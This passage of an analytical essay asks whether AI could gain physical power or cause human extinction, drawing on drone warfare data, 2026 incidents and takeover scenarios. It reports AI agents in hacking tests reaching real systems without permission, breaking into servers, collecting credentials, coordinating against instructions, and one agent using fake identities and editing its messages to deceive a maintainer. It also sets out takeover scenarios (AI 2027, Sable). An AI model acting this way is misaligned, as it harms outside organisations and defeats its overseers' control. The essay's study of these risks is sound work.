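Two drug projects give a rough idea of how much faster AI can design molecules than a laboratory can test them. Inc. Russia reported that Claude, working mostly by itself, designed about 35,000 antibody variants in a month for Divergence Labs, which is developing an allergy treatment. At BigHat Biosciences, Claude proposed changes to two antibody fragments, and an automated laboratory made and tested about 1,010 versions in ten weeks. That is about 440 a month, so Claude designed variants for Divergence Labs roughly 80 times faster than BigHat's laboratory tested them.

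That ratio exaggerates Claude's lead, because a computer can easily produce thousands of variants that aren't worth making. A fairer measure is how long a whole project takes. The founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, and went from an idea for treating two rare muscle diseases to encouraging results in mice in just under 18 months. He now works for Anthropic. Human trials could not start before late 2028.

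Mithril is a harmless example of getting access and fabrication through hired help, and it supports both sides of the argument about nanotechnology. One person and an AI coordinated work that would normally need a team, which is close to what Yudkowsky's scenario assumes. But they needed well over a year to test a fairly conventional idea, even though the laboratories had every reason to cooperate.

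Some of the delay in such projects is avoidable. In the Ginkgo experiment, the basic reaction took about 20 hours, so six rounds needed at least five days, but the project took six months. The last three rounds took two months, half as long as the first three. Better automation and fewer interruptions could probably shorten the work much further. Mouse experiments are harder to speed up because the animals need time to respond.

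For proteins, design is therefore well ahead of fabrication and testing, especially when the protein has to bind to a known target. This lead doesn't extend to the later machines on Drexler's path, which would rely on mechanosynthesis and for which no comparable set of measurements exists. Drexler may still be right that design will be the bottleneck for those machines.

How soon laboratories catch up depends partly on robots. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told reporters that biology needs a robot able to do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that "we aren't really close". Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let AI agents operate physical devices safely. That could remove much of the delay caused by waiting for people, but it wouldn't speed up a 20-hour reaction.

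## Observed cases: drones in war and AI agents acting without permission

In the robot and laboratory experiments, the models had permission to use the equipment, and people were usually present when something went wrong. Events outside the laboratory provide evidence about two of the five steps, access and use. In Ukraine, both armies have killed very large numbers of people with cheap drones. An AI agent is a program in which a model pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. In 2026, AI agents several times reached computers that nobody had allowed them to use.

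### Drones and casualties in Ukraine

Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in the war in Ukraine in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French Institute of International Relations study covered in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimates that drones account for 70 to 80% of the killed and wounded on both sides (Dagens, *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*). Ukraine's General Staff reported that drones killed or irrecoverably wounded 32,739 Russian soldiers in September 2026, about 71% of that month's total of 46,230 (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026).

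Some officials give higher numbers. Euromaidan Press' *96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones* (2026) covers an announcement by the UK defence secretary, John Healey. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones account for 95% of strikes. But a strike can hit a lorry or an empty trench, so his figure isn't a share of casualties.

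Most of the detailed numbers come from Ukraine. Its defence ministry says it has video of every hit and that a separate government body checks the footage. Units also earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to claim too many. As a rough check, a NATO official put Russia's losses in 2026 at about 455,000, according to Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026). By mid-November, Ukraine had attributed more than 320,000 to drones, again about 70%. NATO may rely partly on Ukrainian reports, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the French, Latvian and Ukrainian estimates are close enough that a share of around 70% or more is probably right.

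The drones often cost only several hundred dollars each. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, its military's drone branch, reported 50,289 Russian casualties from September to November 2026, at an average cost of $1,050 per casualty. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) adds that 82 of the branch's own soldiers died in those months. The branch's commander says it causes more than a third of Russian losses with 2% of Ukraine's military personnel, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026).

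Civilians have much less protection. In 2025, drones killed at least 1,376 civilians and wounded at least 10,089, almost three times the toll in 2024. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported these figures from the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent investigators. In the Kherson region, Russian forces have used small drones to hunt individual civilians.

The use of drones in war is strong evidence that small machines can kill people in large numbers without exotic technology. An AI that had many drones and could keep them flying would not need to invent a new weapon to do great harm.

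### More strikes, but few more casualties

Ukraine's count of verified drone strikes rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to about 255,930 in September, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). Casualties grew much less, from almost 30,000 in January to 32,739 in September, according to Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026). Strikes per casualty therefore rose from about 3.5 to 7.8.

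Part of the explanation may be that crews hit more equipment, since the count includes vehicles, warehouses and command posts. Russian soldiers have also adapted. Their army has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because tanks near the front are easy to see and much cheaper drones can destroy them. The published totals can't separate these causes, but they suggest that ten times as many machines would not kill ten times as many people.

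The war is also very small compared with a threat to humanity. Ukraine attributed 302,000 casualties, including the seriously wounded, to drones in the first 300 days of 2026, or about 1,000 a day. At that rate, it would take about 22,000 years to kill or wound everyone alive. Doing so in one year would require a rate about 22,000 times as high, or between 14 and 15 doublings. Models of an industrial explosion describe growth on that scale, but nothing in the war resembles it.

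These losses have not destroyed even one army. Russia recruited about 415,000 soldiers while losing 455,000, so its forces shrank only slowly. According to the Latvian assessment, drones make fighting more dynamic locally but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. One reason is that both sides have them. An AI that attacked with drones would face human armies that also had drones, unless it had first disabled or taken over those drones.

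### What the software does and what people do

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a drone with an onboard computer that takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The software recognises images and steers, and the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that it is very different from the AI in the data centres that run Claude. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares the camera's view with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator would.

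Such software can also choose a target. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says Russia already uses drones equipped with AI against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, but that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)). A Ukrainian air force officer said the extent of Russia's use was hard to judge (Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*). There seems to be no reliable public count of strikes in 2026 in which software picked the target. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

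For now, an operator usually directs the drone to the right area, even if software finishes the attack. One expert told UNN that he didn't expect operators to disappear in the short or medium term. If a drone flew 200 kilometres on its own, he said, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. That concern limits an army that cares whom it hits, but it would matter much less to an attacker who wanted to harm everyone.

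People also do almost all the work before a flight. Factory workers build the drones, a state agency buys them, and soldiers carry them toward the front, launch them and repair the ones that return. Commanders decide where to send them. An attack drone usually makes only one flight, so a force that lost its suppliers would soon run out of drones.

Ground robots have mattered less than flying drones so far. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, covers uncrewed systems on land and at sea as well as in the air. Ukrainian units can exchange their points for uncrewed ground vehicles, and Russian ones appear on the ministry's list of targets hit. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots". But the casualty figures are for flying drones, and no comparable total seems to exist for ground robots. The difference matters for disempowerment because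 holding territory permanently would require machines that could guard and search buildings.

### How well defences have worked

Most small drones depended on a radio link to the operator, so jamming was an obvious defence. Both armies responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and have no signal to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Another response is software that can finish an attack after the drone loses contact. Jamming has therefore pushed both armies towards autonomy, though neither set out to remove people from the decision.

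Defences work better against long-range drones. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that only about 10% reach their targets even when they saturate or break through Russian air defences (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). But Russia has too many scattered sites to defend them all, and Ukraine has become better at finding the unprotected ones. Ukraine is also testing automated gun turrets, which have intercepted their first drones, including jet-powered ones.

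In Ukraine's drone war, neither attackers nor defenders have kept an advantage for long, whereas Freitas expected defenders to have one against replicators. Defenders in Ukraine have had years to adapt and could study crashed drones. They would have much less time in a sudden attack with machines nobody had seen before.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Drones depend on people for a purpose and a target. In the incidents with AI agents, the agents chose targets that nobody had given them, although they reached only software.

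In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. The test environment should have had no open connection to the internet, but agents got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

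Hugging Face noticed the break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers*). OpenAI was slower. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI has since concluded that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

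METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the early warnings or the day the agents took over the research cluster, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of those.

### Three companies and a volunteer who refused

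OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left them connected to the internet.

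The three models involved reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It had considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it wasn't.
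- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but rightly says that three incidents are too few to tell. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything, although the earliest incident happened in April.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

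In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who review proposed changes, and used several invented identities to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several cases had come close to succeeding because stopping them depended on people being alert.

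This incident is the most relevant to the argument about physical danger, because persuading someone is one way an AI could get physical access. It is a weak test of how persuasive a model can be, since software maintainers have good reason to distrust strangers who offer code.

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics site for Australia's public health insurance, though investigators found no patient records among them (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, 2026). In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies*, 2026). The December attacks may have been ordinary crime,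 with a person choosing the targets.

The security firm Manifold has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first harmful act to disclosure was 70 days, and that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Readers can't estimate from the list how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble or how many incidents companies didn't disclose.

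### What the agents were after

None of these agents is known to have had a plan against people. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 (of 898) that they had never solved. Many agents already had the answer but wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, so they spent days breaking into Hugging Face for no gain. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere.

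All of these organisations had asked the models to hack something, and some safeguards were missing. OpenAI later found that its models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when it ran them with the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent doing someone's accounts would behave this way.

But proponents expect a dangerous AI to treat people's rules as obstacles to some other goal, not to hate anyone, and the agents treated rules this way on a small scale. AISI says that nobody told its agent to deceive and that the deception came from pursuing the task. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. They were only collecting passwords for the sake of a test score, but this is early evidence that an AI can seek power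 as a means to an unrelated goal.

The incidents are also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate against people. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a place to exchange messages, divided the work and followed one another's instructions. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it when another agent told it to. In AISI's tests, an agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

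The cooperation was far from complete. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". Others got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause. The agents also had similar training and tasks, so they had more reason to help one another than rival companies' systems would. For copies of one model, Karnofsky's assumption looks more plausible than it did in 2022, but there is still little evidence about AIs from different companies.

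### People who work for an AI

AI agents have openly hired people to do physical work. In 2026, Andon Labs, which had earlier run the butter-delivery tests, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. It also chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers. The staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

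Luna has been a mediocre manager, making mistakes in the staff schedule and placing large orders that the shop didn't need. Andon Labs also runs a café where an agent screened applicants for a barista job, interviewed candidates and made the offer. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

These trials are good evidence that people will take a job from an AI and follow its instructions when the work is ordinary and the pay is secure. But people supplied the money and the lease, and the staff can complain to a human employer or leave. An AI acting without permission would have to arrange the money, premises and employment itself. During its unauthorised attack, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a way to do without one. There seems to be no public case of an agent getting a stranger to do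 harmful physical work without a human behind the request.

### Industrial machinery

AI models have reached industrial controls in authorised tests. The consulting firm Booz Allen built a copy of a factory network in an isolated laboratory, with real controllers and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight attack goals the firm set, and in one test they took control of the arm and moved it (Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026)). In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control equipment in just over 16 minutes.

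People approved every action that could have a physical effect. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen also chose the goals and didn't name the models, and that nobody has replicated the result. Some simple protections worked. In one run, a local setting on the equipment stopped a model from starting a motor remotely. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that Forescout, a security company, still needed considerable human expertise in a separate experiment on industrial controllers and concluded that "substantial barriers remain".

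No AI agent is publicly known to have reached industrial machinery without permission. The closest case is an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, which the security firm Dragos reported in May 2026. An attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, and the AI identified a system at a water utility as a possible route to the utility's controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. Other attacks have disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

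An AI that broke into a plant could probably stop or damage it more easily than use it to make robots. Sabotage may take only one successful intrusion, and it could injure many people if the plant supplied water or power. Making robots would take months of deliveries, repairs and cooperation from staff, who could switch the machines to manual control once they noticed something wrong.

An AI that needs an industrial base seems better off following Karnofsky's strategy of waiting for people to give it access, and some people are already starting to do so. Anthropic has begun a trial of a common standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices, and its first users include advanced manufacturers.

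## Scenario studies of whether AI could kill everyone

The war in Ukraine and the incidents with AI agents come nowhere near threatening all of humanity, so researchers asking whether an AI could kill everyone have to reason about events that haven't happened. Some take the deadliest threats they know of and work out whether an AI could use them to kill every person. Others write a scenario that runs from the present day to extinction and check whether it is coherent.

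### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined three threats in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove this. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

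News coverage often separates people using AI as a weapon from people losing control of it, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) does. RAND's question covers both, since the physical obstacles are much the same whoever chose the goal. The team reached a different conclusion about each threat, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length:

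- Nuclear war: the team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- Pathogens: the team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.
- Geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale: the team called this "a true extinction threat", because it could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. They were unsure what part an AI would play in it.

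Three unconvincing scenarios would not prove the hypothesis, because a fourth might be convincing and refute it. The geoengineering result came close to a refutation, and the team described it as a potential falsification. Vermeer's article for a general audience sounds more reassuring and stresses how hard it would be to cause extinction. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the article could easily miss that the hypothesis nearly failed.

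The nuclear finding also applies only to the weapons that exist now. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, made the same judgement about today's arsenals in a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, but thought a country that really wanted to could build one that might plausibly cause extinction.

The team could not rule extinction out because the obstacles they found were mostly practical. They knew of no law of nature that would protect the last survivors of a pandemic, for example. They concluded that an AI would need four things, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

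- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The last requirement resembles the maintenance problem, but RAND includes it because the first attack would leave survivors, and the AI would have to keep operating to kill them. Even an AI indifferent to its own future would therefore fail to cause extinction if it lost power too early. This reasoning is convincing for a pandemic but less so for a lasting change to the climate, which could keep killing people after the AI had stopped.

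### The last 800,000 people

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The table extends his calculation, starting from eight billion people, and its last column assumes that survivors are spread evenly.

| Share killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of one million |
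|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | 100,000 |
| 99% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 1 |

To go from killing 99.99% of humanity to killing 99.9999%, an attacker would have to kill another 792,000 people, about one in 10,000 of the original population. These would be some of the hardest people to reach, such as islanders, submarine crews and anyone who had gone into hiding, so most of the searching might still remain.

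The number of survivors is a poor guide to whether they could recover, because it also matters how close together they live. If 8,000 people survived, spread evenly across the world's population, a city of a million would contain one of them, who might never meet anyone else. If the same 8,000 lived together on a few islands, they would have families, farms and most of the skills they needed. A pandemic would tend to leave survivors in groups like these, because isolation protects whole communities. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, therefore defines the task of causing extinction as eliminating virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leaving any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

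Several disasters in a row would make survival harder. If a second disaster killed 99% of the 800,000, only 8,000 would be left. The actual number could be higher, because people who had survived the first disaster through isolation or preparation would probably do better than average in the second, or lower, because they would no longer have hospitals, trade or a government to help them. The RAND team accepted that a capable adversary might combine methods, and that a small surviving population could die out in a later natural catastrophe.

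### What RAND's critics object to

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had considered only three methods, though an advanced AI would not be limited to those, and had asked only whether each could kill everyone by itself. RAND's remark about combinations partly answers the second objection, but RAND did not work through a combined scenario, so its findings don't establish whether several methods together could kill everyone.

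Robots would matter most in such a combination. The pathogen scenario ends with isolated groups still alive, and an AI with enough capable robots could send the robots after them. This assumes robots that could cross oceans, find people who were hiding, and get fuel and repairs with nobody left to provide them. RAND had already made "generally capable robotics" or human assistance a condition of its pathogen scenario, so a critic who assumes such robots has met that condition without showing that it was unnecessary.

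The Observatory suggests that such robots may not be far off. A commenter on its post thought existing drones were probably good enough to spread a disease, with human helpers if necessary. But the drones in Ukraine depend on soldiers to launch and repair them. Hired or deceived people could do that work for a while, but they couldn't see an extinction through to the end, because the AI would have to kill them too.

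Two of the three RAND researchers wrote about robots again four months later. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that someone could build a generally capable robot controlled by a general AI in the near future, though they say many problems remain. They worry that a single software update could put millions of robots already in homes and workplaces under the control of a hostile AI or state. Among other measures, they propose favouring specialised robots. This would also make it harder for a hostile AI to maintain the infrastructure it needs, because a million floor cleaners could not repair a power station. They admit that restricting what robots can do might put a country at an economic disadvantage.

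The Observatory's main argument is that RAND set the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after it. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

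The example shows that a government may give up after very few deaths. It is much weaker evidence of how little force an AI would need, because Germany also had an air force over the Netherlands and an army inside it. The Dutch government carried on from London, and the occupation ended after five years when Germany lost the war. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies, but it would have to stay in control without outside help for as long as its plan took.

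RAND's result therefore applies to an AI that attacks a functioning civilisation and has to overcome all its defences at once. It provides little evidence about an AI that people have already put in charge. The last few survivors would be just as hard to find in either case, but an AI in charge could search for decades, using everything humanity had built.

### Where two stories get their robots

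Two roughly book-length stories from 2025 describe an AI of that second kind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time. They drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies.

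In the story, researchers find evidence that an AI called Agent-4 is working against them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could still "pull the plug".

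In the summary of *AI 2027*, the United States government uses its superintelligence to industrialise quickly, and the AI waits until this has produced enough robots before it acts. By then factories and solar panels are spreading across the prairies and ice caps, and a later system, Consensus-1, finds people in the way. In a passage reproduced on Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027* page, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones kill the few who remain. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the AI attacks only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

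Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows Sable, an AI that must acquire, without permission, the means to act in the physical world. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself, raises money through fraud and remote work, and has a human intermediary put advanced robots in a remote barn. The robots are far too few to replace people, so Sable still needs humans to run the world's infrastructure. But it also fears that a military laboratory beyond its reach will build a rival. It responds by causing a pandemic that weakens human control while leaving the infrastructure working.

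Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories begin making androids to replace the people who died. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign its own mind, becomes a superintelligence and develops nanotechnology in about a week, after which it no longer needs people.

| | *AI 2027* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
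|---|---|---|
| First robots | Factories build them with government support | A human intermediary installs a few in a barn |
| Why mass production begins | The race with China | The pandemic has killed too many workers |
| When people start dying | After the robots can replace them | Before the robots can replace them |
| How long the AI needs people | Nearly three years | About three years |
| What ends the dependence | An automated economy | Androids, then nanotechnology |

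In *AI 2027*, robots make it possible for Agent-5 to kill people. In the book, Sable kills people first, and this leads to robots being built. Sable takes the greater risk, because a pandemic that killed too many engineers could shut down the power stations Sable depends on. Agent-5 faces almost no physical risk as long as it keeps looking trustworthy.

Both AIs depend on people for about three years, but this agreement isn't much evidence that three years is right, because the writers belong to overlapping circles. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to work at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Both stories also end with extremely fast physical change. An almost fully automated economy by 2030 would require much faster growth than production data suggest human-run factories could achieve. Whether the nanotechnology research could be done in a week depends on how many experiments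 a superintelligence would need, which is unresolved.

The book's ending also contradicts RAND's finding that none of its three scenarios would plausibly lead to extinction unless someone intended it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably kill people deliberately, but that people might instead die as a side effect if it built so many fusion reactors that the heat boiled the oceans. RAND's conclusion is reasonable for existing threats, but not for an AI with that much industry, which could make the planet uninhabitable without intending to.

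### What a story can test

Writers of a complete scenario have to say what happens at each step, which can expose gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. It can also show that a step requires less than people assumed. For instance, Kokotajlo and colleagues doubted that even a superintelligence could persuade any person to do whatever it wanted, so they left that ability out of their scenario. They think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5, the AI in the scenario, were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

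In the book, Sable has a long-term memory like a person's and thinks as one mind across 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version of the story replaces this with something closer to a scaled-up version of today's language models, which runs as many separate copies. The plot still works, so the risk it describes does not obviously depend on those abilities. This doesn't show that a real model could carry out the plot.

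Both stories depend much more on robots than on nanotechnology or the race with China. Without nanotechnology, Sable would still have androids and a shrinking human population. OpenBrain's AI could still spread without the race, though probably more slowly. But if robots never became able to run power stations and chip plants, neither AI could kill everyone and keep running. RAND's list of requirements shares this assumption, so it is the most useful one for sceptics and proponents to debate.

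Scenarios can show where people might have interrupted an AI's plan. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue superintelligence would face many physical limits, which would create natural checkpoints where researchers could step in. *AI 2027* describes how checkpoints might fail. People see each one but let the AI through because they want what it offers. In the alternative ending, a committee chooses to slow down and humans survive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that governments in Sable's world could make DNA laboratories check their orders and could greatly improve internet security. They think extra time would help only if people used it to change course.

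A story can still be unlikely as a whole, because the chances of its turning points multiply, as they do across the five steps. A plot with 12 turning points at 80% each has only about a 7% chance of happening. In *One Extinction Scenario*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly stress that Part II isn't a prediction and that they mean only the ending as a forecast, since any particular path soon becomes very improbable as the choices add up.

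A detailed scenario cannot be more probable than the general outcome it leads to. For example, every case in which an AI hides robots in a barn and then causes a pandemic is also a case in which an AI causes a pandemic. Readers tend to judge the detailed version more probable because it is easier to picture, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Critics can make a similar error in reverse when they find one absurd detail and conclude that the outcome is absurd as well. Other paths might lead to the same outcome, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the scenario.

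*AI 2027* makes dated claims that can turn out wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and think later progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. They have since added that 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the scenario, nearly all the robots appear and all the deaths occur after 2026. Accurate early predictions about software would be a reason to trust their judgement about software, but only a slight reason to trust what they say about factories.

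### Why catastrophe and disempowerment take less

In Sable's story, 800 million people are dead within six months of the outbreak, while the AI still depends on human workers and has only a few robots. This would be the worst catastrophe in history, but causing it requires much less than causing extinction. The AI doesn't have to find people in hiding, and it doesn't have to replace power station workers, because most of them are still alive. Of RAND's four requirements, a catastrophe clearly needs only control of something dangerous and enough secrecy or persuasion to use it.

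Disempowerment may not require any deaths. In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains most of its influence by advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. There are a few thousand of these people at most, and they are easy to contact. To kill everyone, an AI would have to reach eight billion people, including those who had fled. An AI that governed through officials would also need few robots of its own, because it could use the police, soldiers and engineers those officials already commanded.

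A small group of people could hold the power instead. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials, who use it largely for good. Alexander describes the result as rule by a double-digit number of people who are too divided to become very oppressive. If they were more united or less kind, everyone else could lose control of the future even if no robots attacked anyone.

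There might be no identifiable takeover. A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* contrasts the sudden events in both stories with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over time and may eventually die out. The physical machines involved would mostly be ones that people had bought and installed for their own reasons.

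An AI that ruled through people would need less machinery, but it would have to keep those people obedient permanently. In both stories the AI stops needing people after about three years, so neither is a long test of that obedience. There is also no agreed threshold for when the danger begins. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

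## Expert surveys and risk assessments

There is no agreed threshold and no past case to count, so people who want to put a number on this danger have to ask experts or build an estimate from smaller guesses. Both methods depend heavily on judgement. *Extinction of the human species* points out that humans are so unlike other species that past extinctions provide little guidance.

### A questionnaire in Oxford

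*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports on an informal questionnaire from a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess of the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. The table shows some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
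| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as the two most likely causes of human extinction, with equal probability. They thought the weapons were twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but apparently expected an AI that killed a billion to kill everyone. They also rated nanotechnology weapons as ten times as likely as nanotechnology accidents to cause extinction, which fits Drexler's later view that accidents were the smaller danger.

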